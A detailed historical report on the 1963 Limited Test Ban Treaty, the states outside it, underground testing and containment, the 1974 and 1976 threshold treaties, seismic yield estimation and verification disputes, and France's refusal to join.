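# States outside the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty and the handling of underground nuclear tests

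## What the 1963 treaty banned and which states stayed outside it

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty, forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions as long as their radioactive debris does not cross a border. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the treaty, and 125 members of the United Nations now belong to it. China, France and North Korea, three of the nine states that have nuclear weapons, never joined. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

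The treaty grew out of public alarm over fallout, the radioactive particles that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and that often come down far away. The test that caused the most alarm took place in March 1954, when the United States set off an experimental hydrogen device at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of eight megatons and got about fifteen. (Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons and a megaton is a million.) The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, an official history of the negotiations, records that dangerous fallout spread far beyond the area the planners had estimated. It fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and both the crew and the people of a nearby atoll developed radiation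 sickness. Radioactive rain from a Soviet hydrogen bomb test also fell on Japan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) reports that researchers in the United States who collected children's milk teeth found a marked rise in strontium-90, a radioactive isotope, in children born after large-scale testing began. Test ban talks opened in May 1955 and took eight years to produce a treaty.

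### The treaty article by article

The text has five articles and fits on about two pages of the UK Government's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964), the official British printing. Nearly all the substance is in Article I. Each party promises not to test nuclear weapons, and to stop anyone else from testing them wherever it has jurisdiction or control, in three environments:

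- the atmosphere
- anywhere beyond the atmosphere, including outer space
- under water, including territorial waters and the high seas

The ban also covers "any other nuclear explosion". Engineers at the time hoped to dig harbors and canals with nuclear charges, and without this clause a government could have passed off a bomb test as a digging project. George Ball, the acting Secretary of State, explained to President Kennedy that the treaty prohibits peaceful explosions because they are difficult to tell from weapons tests without additional controls.

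The treaty does not explicitly permit underground tests. They are legal because Article I does not forbid them, and the word "underground" appears only in a passage about a future treaty that would ban all tests. Article I does forbid an explosion "in any other environment" if it causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territory of the state responsible. It sets no minimum amount, so read literally, any trace of debris across the border is a breach. That reading caused problems later, when underground tests leaked (known as venting).

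The second paragraph of Article I bars each party from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" a forbidden explosion "anywhere". This is the only provision that bears on tests by states outside the treaty. It does not bind those states, but a party that helped China or France with an atmospheric test would be in breach. The treaty does not prohibit a party from helping with an underground test if the debris stays inside the testing state's borders.

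Article II deals with amendments. A majority of all parties must approve one, and that majority must include the three original parties, so each of the three has a veto. (Some members later tried this route to a complete ban, without success.)

Article III opens the treaty to all states and makes the three original parties, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, its depositaries, meaning the governments that receive and keep the documents by which states join. Most treaties have only one depositary, but under this one a state can deal with Washington, London, Moscow or any combination of them. The article also required only the three original parties to ratify the treaty before it entered into force, so no other government could delay it by not joining. Their foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on August 5, 1963, the US Senate consented by 80 votes to 19 on September 24, and the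 treaty entered into force on October 10.

Article IV gives the treaty unlimited duration but lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. A series of tests by a hostile state outside the treaty could well qualify, so the clause gave members some protection against states that did not join.

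The treaty's five articles do not provide for inspectors, a monitoring agency or a complaints procedure. *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT)*, a reference page by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that the treaty has no international verification and that each party may monitor the others by its own technical means.

### Why underground tests stayed legal

The negotiators spent most of those eight years seeking a complete ban. They failed because they could not agree on how to detect cheating. Other countries can collect the debris from a test in the air, but an underground test mainly produces tremors, which can be hard to tell from an earthquake's.

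In October 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to President Eisenhower that no explosion could escape notice abroad, so the powers could simply promise to stop testing. Eisenhower thought this was true only of the largest weapons. In the summer of 1958 experts from eight countries met in Geneva and worked out a monitoring network of 170 to 180 posts on land and ten on ships. They accepted that instruments could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake, and that inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. New data from American underground tests then showed that the experts' methods worked less well than they had believed. Seismic events below 4.75 on the Richter scale needed further research before any control system could monitor them reliably.

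By the early 1960s, much of the dispute was over the number of on-site inspections. The Soviet government would allow no more than three a year on its territory. The Americans and British argued that science should decide the number, and the Americans eventually said they could accept a minimum of seven, which the Soviets refused. The two sides also disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search, which nationalities could serve on the teams and what kind of tremor would justify a visit. A compromise on the number would not have resolved these other disagreements. These details come from a U.S. Department of State history, which gives an American account of the dispute. The Soviets argued that national monitoring posts and automatic seismic stations made international inspection unnecessary.

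Meanwhile the three powers had tried to stop testing without a treaty. From November 1958 none of them tested, under a loose set of public statements, each with its own qualifications. France had made no such promise. It exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and its fourth in April 1961, and in May 1961 the Soviet government warned that more French tests might compel it to resume its own. France did not test again that summer, but the Soviet Union resumed on September 1, and the United States followed two weeks later. The timing makes the French tests look more like an excuse than a cause, but the three powers had no way to remove that excuse.

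The deadlock ended when the two sides agreed to leave out underground tests, which were harder to detect. On July 2, 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side trusted its existing instruments to detect violations. His government had rejected the same idea from the Americans and British a year earlier. Talks opened in Moscow on July 15 and took ten days.

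### Signing, ratifying and acceding

A state normally joins a treaty in two steps, by signing it and later ratifying it. When a treaty requires ratification, as this one does, a signature does not yet bind the state, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The signatory must still refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification is the act by which the state consents to be bound, usually after its parliament has approved. A state that missed the signing period can instead accede in a single step, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

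The signing period for the Limited Test Ban Treaty ended when the treaty entered into force on October 10, 1963. Since then, states have joined by accession, as South Africa did that same day, or by succession if they are new states taking over the commitments of an older one. The treaty binds a new party from the date it deposits its document, and the existing parties have no vote. China, France or North Korea could join at any time.

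The Limited Test Ban Treaty does not bind states that have not joined it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force. Any other state is a "third State", and a treaty cannot impose obligations on it without its consent. French and Chinese atmospheric tests after 1963 did not breach the Limited Test Ban Treaty because neither state had joined it.

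However, Article 38 of the convention, reproduced in MLAUS's *Session 11 VCLT Articles 39. and 40*, allows a treaty rule to bind states outside the treaty if it becomes international custom, meaning a rule that states generally follow because they regard it as law. One could argue that the ban on atmospheric tests has since become custom, but it is much harder to argue that it already was in the 1960s and 1970s, when two of the five states then known to have the bomb were openly testing in the atmosphere.

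### Who belongs and who does not

The treaty had 125 parties as of May 5, 2026, all of them UN members, according to the newest count, in *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* from the Centre for International Law in Singapore. Taiwan makes one more. It signed in 1963 and ratified in 1964 as the Republic of China, when its government still held China's seat at the United Nations. The authorities there say they will continue to abide by the treaty, and the United States regards them as bound by it, but none of this binds the government in Beijing.

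Ten more states signed the treaty in 1963 but never ratified it: Algeria, Burkina Faso, Burundi, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Haiti, Mali, Paraguay, Portugal and Somalia. As signatories, they have only a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

That leaves 58 UN members, plus the Vatican and Palestine, that neither signed nor joined later. Some, like Albania, Cuba and Saudi Arabia, were independent in 1963 and could have signed. Many others were not yet independent, and most of those have probably seen little reason to join because they have nothing to test. Among them, the Marshall Islands, which include Bikini, and Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had its main test site, have more reason than most to care about fallout. Vietnam is unusual because the government in Saigon signed in October 1963, but the later unified state told the United States in 1979 and 1980 that Saigon's treaties did not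 bind it.

Only a handful of these states matter for limiting nuclear tests. The table gives the position of each of the nine nuclear-armed states. If a state deposited its ratification in several capitals on different days, the table lists the earliest date.

| State | Signed | Ratified | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | August 5, 1963 | October 10, 1963 | Original party |
| Russia (as the Soviet Union) | August 5, 1963 | October 10, 1963 | Original party |
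| Britain | August 5, 1963 | October 10, 1963 | Original party |
| India | August 8, 1963 | October 10, 1963 | Party |
| Israel | August 8, 1963 | January 15, 1964 | Party |
| Pakistan | August 14, 1963 | March 3, 1988 | Party |
| China | Never | Never | Outsider |
| France | Never | Never | Outsider |
| North Korea | Never | Never | Outsider |

Pakistan signed the treaty but did not ratify it for almost twenty-five years. Russia is a party on the basis of a January 1992 note in which it told the United States that it would continue to fulfill the Soviet Union's international agreements.

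### Why published counts differ

Membership figures for the treaty differ, mainly because each of the three depositaries keeps its own list. Chile, Libya, Pakistan, Tanzania and Uruguay deposited their ratifications in London but not in Washington. The *UK Depositary Status List* therefore shows them as full parties, while the American list, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, shows them only as signatories because, apart from the original parties' signatures, it records only actions taken in Washington. Jamaica and Costa Rica ratified in Washington, and the London list leaves their ratification dates blank.

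Diplomatic recognition was a further complication, because many governments in 1963 did not recognize each other, and several attached statements saying so. Kuwait declared that its ratification implied no recognition of Israel, and South Korea made a similar reservation without naming anyone. Britain stated that no regime would gain recognition by signing. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists Taiwan as having signed and ratified in Moscow. Taiwan far more likely did so in Washington, since the Soviet Union recognized Beijing and the American list of acts in Washington includes Taiwan's entry.

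Compilers also count the parties differently. The U.S. Department of State gave a total of 117 parties (94 ratifications and 23 accessions) in a table whose latest entry dates from 1991, before most of the Soviet and Yugoslav successor states had joined. The total leaves out Ukraine and Belarus, which had ratified separately in 1963, because the United States treated their ratifications as part of the Soviet one. The UK Parliament's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* lists Algeria, which only signed, under "Parties", along with Aruba, which is not a sovereign state, and Czechoslovakia, which no longer exists.

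Some entries are wrong. NTI gives 185 ratifications, about sixty too many. The Dutch government's treaty database, in Verdragenbank's *Treaty banning nuclear weapon tests in the atmosphere, in outer space*, lists China as acceding on February 28, 1991, which is almost certainly a clerical error. Accession requires a deposit with the depositaries, and neither the British list nor the American one, which runs to August 1994, shows a Chinese deposit.

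### Two meanings of "outside the treaty"

People use the phrase "outside the Limited Test Ban Treaty" both for states that never joined and for tests that the treaty does not cover. China's atmospheric tests in the 1970s were of a kind the treaty forbids, but China was not bound by it because it had never joined. The United States, an original party, could legally test under the Nevada desert in the same years as long as no debris left the country. North Korea is outside the treaty in both senses because it has never joined and has tested only underground, where a member could have tested too.

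Underground testing by treaty members was a significant practice. *30 years later* (2026), from IPPNW, a federation of physicians against nuclear war, describes how the nuclear weapon states continued testing underground after 1963 to keep developing new weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that ending atmospheric tests limited some kinds of contamination, while large amounts of other harmful material went into the ground.

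This gap in the treaty is still open. NTI calls the 1963 treaty redundant since states signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), the 1996 agreement against all nuclear tests, but the CTBT is not in force. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026, Associated Press) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. Either could test underground without breaching the Limited Test Ban Treaty if the debris stayed within its borders.

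## Underground tests by treaty members and the 150-kiloton limit

After 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did all their testing underground, and the two superpowers together tested more than before. The United States set off 268 nuclear explosions from 1953 to 1962 and at least 385 in the decade from 1963. The Soviet total fell from 218 to 157, but the earlier figure includes a burst of tests in 1961 and 1962, just before the treaty. EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes the rise in underground testing. The rise was very steep, since only 22 tests, all of them American, had taken place underground between 1951 and 1958.

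The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the Limited Test Ban Treaty on condition that the government keep up an aggressive underground testing program, and President Kennedy promised one.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 was the first agreement to restrict underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep each test at or below 150 kilotons, more than eleven times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but did not limit the number of tests. Even this high limit was hard to enforce, because each side had to estimate the size of the other's tests from tremors recorded thousands of kilometers away.

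### Keeping the debris underground

Most American tests took place at the bottom of deep shafts in the Nevada desert. Engineers lowered the device and its instruments, then packed the shaft with fill and gas-tight plugs. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on science, reviews how well this worked. Its third chapter, *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, explains why the debris usually stays underground.

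The device releases its energy within a microsecond. Within tens of milliseconds, the heat vaporizes the metal canister and the nearest rock, and the hot gas, mostly steam, expands to form a cavity. The cavity stops growing after a few tenths of a second, when its pressure has dropped to roughly the weight of the rock above. Meanwhile, a shock wave pushes the surrounding rock outward. Once the wave passes, the rock springs back and presses in on the cavity from all sides. Engineers call this shell of squeezed rock a containment cage. It closes cracks opened by the explosion and stops new ones from forming. Over the following hours or days, the gas cools, the roof of the cavity often falls in, and the ground above may sink into a crater.

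Rock does not have to be strong to contain an underground explosion. Porous rock helps because gas seeps into the pores and loses pressure. Waterlogged clay is dangerous because it is too weak to hold a containment cage together.

Engineers learned by trial and error how deep a device had to go. Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test in September 1957, was the first that they designed to keep everything underground, and it succeeded. From it they derived a rule that the depth in feet should be 300 times the cube root of the yield in kilotons. The next few tests sat deeper than the rule required, simply because it was convenient to dig lower in the mesa. Nobody tried the exact depth until October 1958, when a test called Blanca blew radioactive material out through the surface. By the 1980s the working rule was

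$$\text{depth in feet} = 400 \times (\text{yield in kilotons})^{1/3}$$

or about 122 meters times the cube root of the yield. A 150-kiloton device therefore needs about 650 meters of rock above it. The cube root comes from geometry: the volume of rock that an explosion breaks grows roughly in proportion to its energy, and the radius of a sphere grows with the cube root of its volume. Eight times the yield needs only twice the depth. Planners put into the formula the largest yield they thought the device could possibly produce, and they never went shallower than 600 feet, so the formula mattered only above about 3.4 kilotons.

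### Chagan, Baneberry and the debris clause

After the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, underground tests by both countries leaked radioactive debris across borders, which the treaty prohibited. The National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified documents, found that these leaks caused problems in US-Soviet relations and possible health hazards.

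On January 15, 1965, the Soviet Union exploded a device of about 140 kilotons at Chagan, in Kazakhstan, to dig a reservoir. The test was underground only in a loose sense, because the device was less than 180 meters down, while the American rule for containment would have called for more than 630. The explosion left a huge crater, and some of the debris drifted as far as Japan. When the United States asked for an explanation, the Soviet government replied that too little material had escaped to count as a violation, and the Americans let the matter drop.

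In its reply, the Soviet Union interpreted the treaty as setting a minimum amount of debris, but the text contains no such minimum. The United States probably had its own reasons not to insist on the strict reading. Its Plowshare program was exploring the same kind of digging, and one proposal would have used about 250 nuclear explosions to cut a second canal through Panama. Planners expected to evacuate 16,000 square kilometers during the work and for several months afterward. A strict reading of the debris clause would have made such a project almost impossible. In December 1968, a Plowshare cratering test called Schooner released radioactivity beyond the test site, and the government approved no more tests of this kind.

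Baneberry, in contrast, was supposed to stay underground. The United States exploded this device of about 10 kilotons in Nevada on December 18, 1970, roughly 900 feet down, slightly deeper than the later rule requires. A 315-foot fissure opened near the shaft, and gas poured out, exposing 86 workers to radiation. The gas probably escaped because waterlogged clay was too weak to support the containment cage, a buried ridge of hard rock reflected the blast back, and a nearby fault provided a way out. *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* states that trackers followed the debris "as far as the Canadian border", while the National Security Archive reports that it crossed the border and that Canadian authorities detected it. The difference matters legally because only debris that left the country could breach the treaty.

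The United States stopped testing for seven months and tightened its procedures. The Office of Technology Assessment's figures for Nevada and other American underground tests, given in curies (a unit of radioactivity), show a large improvement.

| Source of release | Curies |
|---|---|
| Atmospheric tests in Nevada, 1951–1963 | 12 billion |
| Underground tests, 1958–1970 | 25.3 million |
| Baneberry alone (part of the line above) | 6.7 million |
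| Underground tests, 1971–1988 | 54,000 |
| A single one-kiloton explosion above ground, for comparison | 10 million |

Two-thirds of the 54,000 curies came from one test, Mighty Oak in 1986, when operators deliberately vented a tunnel to recover equipment. A comparable study of the Soviet program came only after the Cold War, when Adushkin (2001) wrote *The Containment of Soviet Underground Nuclear Explosions* to match the American report.

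Neither superpower treated a leak as a reason to leave the treaty, although each accused the other of violations. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) suggests that this is because a leak brings no military advantage, making it only a technical violation if the treaty's purpose is arms control, though a substantive one if the purpose is to protect the environment. The office's 1989 report gives the practical standard as no debris "detected" abroad, which is weaker than the treaty's wording because debris can be present without being detected. The treaty has no complaints procedure, so in practice the limit on leaks depended on what the two governments were willing to protest about.

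### The treaties of 1974 and 1976

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on July 3, 1974. It limits underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons and confines them to specified sites. The limit did not apply until March 31, 1976, so both sides had almost two years to finish larger tests.

The treaty ruled out tests as large as some the United States had recently carried out. In the Cannikin test of November 1971, it had exploded the warhead of an anti-missile weapon under Amchitka Island in Alaska. The official yield was "less than five megatons", too large to test safely in Nevada. But most weapons development could continue under a 150-kiloton ceiling, and the Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that the test treaties had not prevented new types of warheads and bombs. The limit also made the worst possible accident less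 severe. The office estimated that a massive leak from a 150-kiloton test would release about as much radioactivity as a 15-kiloton explosion above ground.

A protocol to the treaty was meant to help each side check the other's compliance. Each would hand over geological data on its test areas, along with the yields of two explosions in each geologically distinct area. The other side could compare those yields with the tremors it had recorded to learn how strongly a given yield shook the ground there. But the protocol took effect only on ratification, and it gave neither side a way to confirm the reported yields.

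Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them.

Peaceful explosions needed a separate agreement because a government could otherwise have called an oversized weapon test an excavation and held it away from the declared sites. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, signed on May 28, 1976, sets the same 150-kiloton limit for a single explosion. Because digging a canal might require many charges at once, the treaty allows a group of explosions to total up to 1,500 kilotons if none exceeds 150. When a group totals more than 150 kilotons, the other side has the right to send observers. This was a notable concession by the Soviet government, which had spent years resisting inspectors during the earlier test ban talks, although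 few such explosions were ever likely.

President Ford sent both treaties to the Senate in July 1976, but the Senate did not consent to them for fourteen years. Meanwhile, both governments said they would respect the limit, and as signatories they were already obliged not to defeat the treaties' purpose. A major American objection to ratification was that the United States could not measure Soviet tests well enough. The objection was somewhat circular, because ratification would have triggered the exchange of data that could improve the measurements.

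### Estimating yield from a tremor

An underground explosion sends out several kinds of seismic wave. The fastest, the P wave, is a wave of compression that travels through the body of the Earth much as sound travels through air. Seismologists measure the height of its trace, $A$, and the time it takes to complete one cycle, $T$, and calculate a magnitude:

$$m_b = \log_{10}(A/T) + B$$

Here $B$ corrects for the distance between the explosion and the station. A second formula connects magnitude to yield:

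$$\text{magnitude} = a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{yield in kilotons})$$

The trouble arose because the constants $a$ and $b$ have to be derived from explosions of known yield. Western seismologists knew the yields of American tests and a few French ones, but the Soviet government had announced very few of its own, so the seismologists began by treating Soviet tests as if they had taken place in Nevada.

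The Nevada test site lies in a geologically young region where the deep rock is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the wave well. A bomb exploded in Kazakhstan therefore produces a larger tremor abroad than the same bomb exploded in Nevada.

The US government's own constants were still secret in 1988, but seismologists commonly use about 4.45 and 0.75 for Kazakhstan. A tremor of magnitude 6.1 then gives

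$$\log_{10}(\text{yield}) = \frac{6.1 - 4.45}{0.75} = 2.2$$

which is a yield of about 160 kilotons. The usual constants for Nevada are about 3.92 and 0.81. With these, the logarithm comes to 2.69 and the yield to about 490 kilotons. An analyst with the wrong constants would see a test at more than three times the legal limit, when the real one was so close to 150 kilotons that measurement error could account for the excess.

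Seismologists can check the two pairs of constants, which give magnitudes that differ by 0.4 at 150 kilotons, against independent evidence. Surface waves travel through the Earth's outer layers and largely miss the hot rock under Nevada. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that when seismologists compared P waves with surface waves at both sites, they found Nevada's P waves too weak by 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. Studies of heat flow and electrical conductivity also pointed to hot rock under the western United States.

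Because the scale is logarithmic, small errors in magnitude become large errors in yield. With the Kazakhstan constants, an error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the yield estimate by more than a third. Station readings typically scatter by 0.3 or 0.4 before analysts correct for local conditions, and by 0.1 to 0.15 afterward. Averaging many stations reduces this scatter but does not correct a wrong assumption about the rock under the test site.

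### The dispute over Soviet compliance

In March 1987 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit. One argument for the charge was that several Soviet tests had produced much larger P waves than American tests of 150 kilotons. The other was that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan became markedly larger about two years after the treaty was signed, so the later tests must have exceeded the limit if the earlier ones had reached it.

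The first argument depends almost entirely on the correction for geology. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduced calculations by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues for the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. With a correction of 0.35, the P waves gave yields from 140 to 176 kilotons, with an average of 153. Adding surface waves where they were available brought the average to 150. These results are consistent with a country testing up to the limit but not above it. With a correction of 0.25, though, each P-wave estimate would rise by about a third, and the average would exceed 200 kilotons. Sykes chose 0.35 because it made the P-wave estimates agree with the surface-wave estimates, which is sensible but still an inference. Over the previous decade, government panels of seismologists had repeatedly recommended larger corrections, and the US government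 had raised its figure several times.

The growth in the Kazakhstan tests is weaker evidence because a similar pattern had occurred there in the two years before the treaty. The Soviets may also have moved their larger tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya, their Arctic site.

In early 1987 the Defense Department told two Senate committees that seismic estimates had a "factor-of-two uncertainty", so that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. The figure fairly described the methods then in use, but it made cheating sound much easier than it was. A factor of two means that 95 percent of measurements fall between half and twice the true yield. The chance that a 300-kiloton explosion would register as 150 or less is therefore below one in 40. The chance that two such explosions would both register that low is about one in 1,600, and for three it is about one in 64,000.

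Measurement error can also make a country that complies with the limit appear to exceed it. If a country exploded twenty devices at exactly 150 kilotons and an observer measured each with a factor-of-two uncertainty, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one would measure 225 kilotons or more. By one method of estimation, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed the limit, as did about the same number of American tests.

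This reasoning works only for random errors, which differ from test to test and can't be predicted by a cheater. An error in the geological correction is the same every time. If Washington had subtracted too much and Moscow knew it, the Soviets could have tested somewhat above the limit repeatedly. But the main dispute in the 1980s was whether Washington was subtracting too little. Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, concluded from statistical studies that the Soviets were observing a yield limit consistent with 150 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed. The administration's accusation looks weak on this evidence, though only a Soviet explosion of known yield could settle what the correction should be.

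### The joint experiment and ratification

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests on site with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten meters from the one that holds the device and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and recorders at the surface track how fast its working length shrinks. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so engineers can determine the yield from the speed if they know the properties of the rock.

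The administration proposed using CORRTEX, whose uncertainty it stated as a factor of 1.3, on every test above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that seismology could do as well if both sides first calibrated the Soviet site with a few explosions of known yield. After that, a foreign team would not need to be present at each test. CORRTEX also requires advance notice and the host's cooperation, so it could not detect a secret test. The office considered CORRTEX most useful for calibrating the seismometers.

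American scientists were already working in Kazakhstan by then, under an agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations around the test site. The Soviets also set off chemical explosions of known size so the scientists could study how waves traveled through the local rock. In December 1987 the American and Soviet governments agreed to let each other measure nuclear tests.

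In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, a Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada on August 17, and an American team measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on September 14. Both sides took measurements at the shaft as well as with seismometers. This gave American seismologists a Soviet nuclear test whose yield Americans had measured on site. Before the experiment, the Office of Technology Assessment had pointed out that the Soviet Union's offer to allow such measurements was evidence that it had complied with the limit. Calibrating the site would improve yield estimates for earlier explosions, so a government that had been cheating would have had good reason to refuse.

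The two governments then wrote new verification protocols and signed them in June 1990. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, each side gained the right to take measurements at the test site and to use seismic stations on the other's territory. During these visits, foreign technicians could also learn things they had not come to measure. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990), the product of more than two years' work, therefore examined counterintelligence as well as monitoring. The Senate consented to both treaties that September, and they entered into force on December 11, 1990.

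By then the Soviet Union had already carried out its last nuclear test, on October 24, so the limit had restrained Soviet testing only while the treaty was unratified. The United States tested under the ratified treaty for less than two years before stopping in September 1992. China, which was bound by neither agreement, exceeded 150 kilotons in a test that year.

### How decoupling hides a test

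Seismometers had improved greatly since 1963. In July 1985, instruments in Norway clearly recorded a 0.25-kiloton Soviet explosion from 3,800 kilometers away. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that stations outside the Soviet Union could identify explosions of about one kiloton as long as nobody tried to hide them.

The most effective way to hide an underground test is decoupling, or exploding the device in a large cavity. In an ordinary test, the device sits in a tight hole, and the blast crushes the surrounding rock and pushes it permanently outward, which produces strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the blast spreads over a much greater area of wall, and the pressure stays low enough for the rock to flex and spring back. Much less of the energy goes into seismic waves as a result.

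The United States tested the idea in a Mississippi salt dome. A 5.3-kiloton explosion called Salmon left a cavity there in 1964, and two years later a 0.38-kiloton device called Sterling exploded inside it. The low-frequency waves were about 70 times weaker than those from an ordinary test of the same size. Earlier theoretical estimates had reached 200 or more. A 70-fold reduction lowers the magnitude by about 1.85 units. With the Kazakhstan constants, a five-kiloton explosion would drop from about magnitude 5.0 to 3.1, where many small earthquakes and mining blasts produce similar signals.

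The effect is much smaller at high frequencies. At 20 cycles per second, the Mississippi data showed a reduction by a factor of only about seven. But high-frequency waves fade with distance, so stations have to be fairly close to the test to use them.

Decoupling posed little threat to the 150-kiloton limit, because the Office of Technology Assessment did not think anyone could secretly build a cavity large and strong enough for a test of even ten kilotons. It was a much more serious problem for a total ban. Most experts thought that a good network inside the Soviet Union and strict rules on large chemical explosions could monitor a limit of around five kilotons. They did not agree that such a network could reliably identify hidden tests below one or two kilotons. The CTBT bans all nuclear tests, so its global monitoring network also has to work in this range.

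### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan also tested underground while belonging to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and the 150-kiloton limit did not apply to them. India exploded its first device under the Rajasthan desert on May 18, 1974, less than two months before Nixon and Brezhnev signed their agreement. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, but the 1963 treaty covers peaceful explosions and weapon tests alike. Other countries responded by restricting trade, and the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control what they sold.

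India tested again in 1998, announcing three explosions on May 11 and two on May 13. Pakistan, which had been a party to the treaty for ten years, announced five on May 28 and one on May 30. The UN Security Council condemned both countries, and the United States imposed sanctions. Both governments declared moratoriums on testing, which they could end without breaking any treaty.

The yields are still in dispute, partly because nobody had calibrated the sites. India announced a total of more than 50 kilotons for May 11, but foreign stations recorded a magnitude of only about 5.2. That magnitude corresponds to 10 kilotons with the Kazakhstan constants and 38 with the Nevada constants. Rajasthan's old, stable crust is probably more like Kazakhstan's, so the lower figure is likely more accurate, although Indian weapon scientists have defended the announced yield. Foreign seismologists found no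 signal from the May 13 explosions, which India put at less than one kiloton in total.

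## France: from refusal to the end of testing in 1996

France never joined the Limited Test Ban Treaty, although the three governments that negotiated it said they wanted France to take part. President Charles de Gaulle announced the refusal at a press conference on July 29, 1963, four days after negotiators in Moscow initialed the text. France then carried out most of its tests in the South Pacific, first in the air and later underground, and did not stop testing until January 1996.

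### De Gaulle's reasons

De Gaulle said he was satisfied that the three powers had given up some of their own tests, but he complained that the agreement did not change the threat that American and Soviet weapons posed to the world. Time's *Cold War*, a report on the press conference, quotes him as saying that the treaty "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us." He went on, "France will not be diverted from equipping herself with the means of immeasurable destruction". If France gave up its small nuclear force, he said, "her own security and her own independence would never more belong to her."

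The French foreign ministry set out the case more fully that October in a circular to its embassies, reproduced in CVCE's *Dépêche circulaire du Quai d'Orsay sur les expériences atomiques françaises* (2014). The ministry argued that the treaty did not destroy, limit or control any category of weapon. The nuclear powers could keep adding to their stockpiles and improving their weapons through underground tests, so the treaty's main effect was to freeze the American and Soviet lead. The Americans admitted to having tens of thousands of warheads, and Kennedy had said he would keep the Johnston Island test base ready in case he needed to resume atmospheric tests. France preferred to begin disarmament with the missiles and aircraft that carry nuclear weapons, because the stockpiles of bombs had grown too large to track down.

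The ministry was right about underground testing, which the two superpowers stepped up after 1963. But the treaty also allowed France to test underground, as it had already begun doing in Algeria. By joining, France would have given up its planned atmospheric tests in the Pacific, where the government had decided in July 1962, a year before the Moscow talks, to build a test site. De Gaulle's alternative, a four-power conference on dismantling delivery systems, also had little chance of success, and Time thought he knew it was hopeless. France also had a seat on the disarmament committee in Geneva but, according to the IAEA, never occupied it.

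### The French signature in the Soviet draft

The Soviet Union at first wanted the treaty to depend on France. The draft that Khrushchev handed over on July 15 named France alongside the three negotiating powers and made France's signature a condition of entry into force. De Gaulle could then have blocked the treaty by not signing.

Lord Hailsham, the British negotiator, was the first to object to the mention of France in Khrushchev's draft, saying he did not see how anyone could secure French adherence. His American colleague Averell Harriman then asked to settle the three-power agreement first and take up the matter with France later. Harriman reported to Washington in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev agreed it would be tactless to decide the question in France's absence. Khrushchev said he had included France to draw attention to the problem and had never made its signature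 a precondition. When Harriman asked whether the reference would come out, Khrushchev replied that it evidently would.

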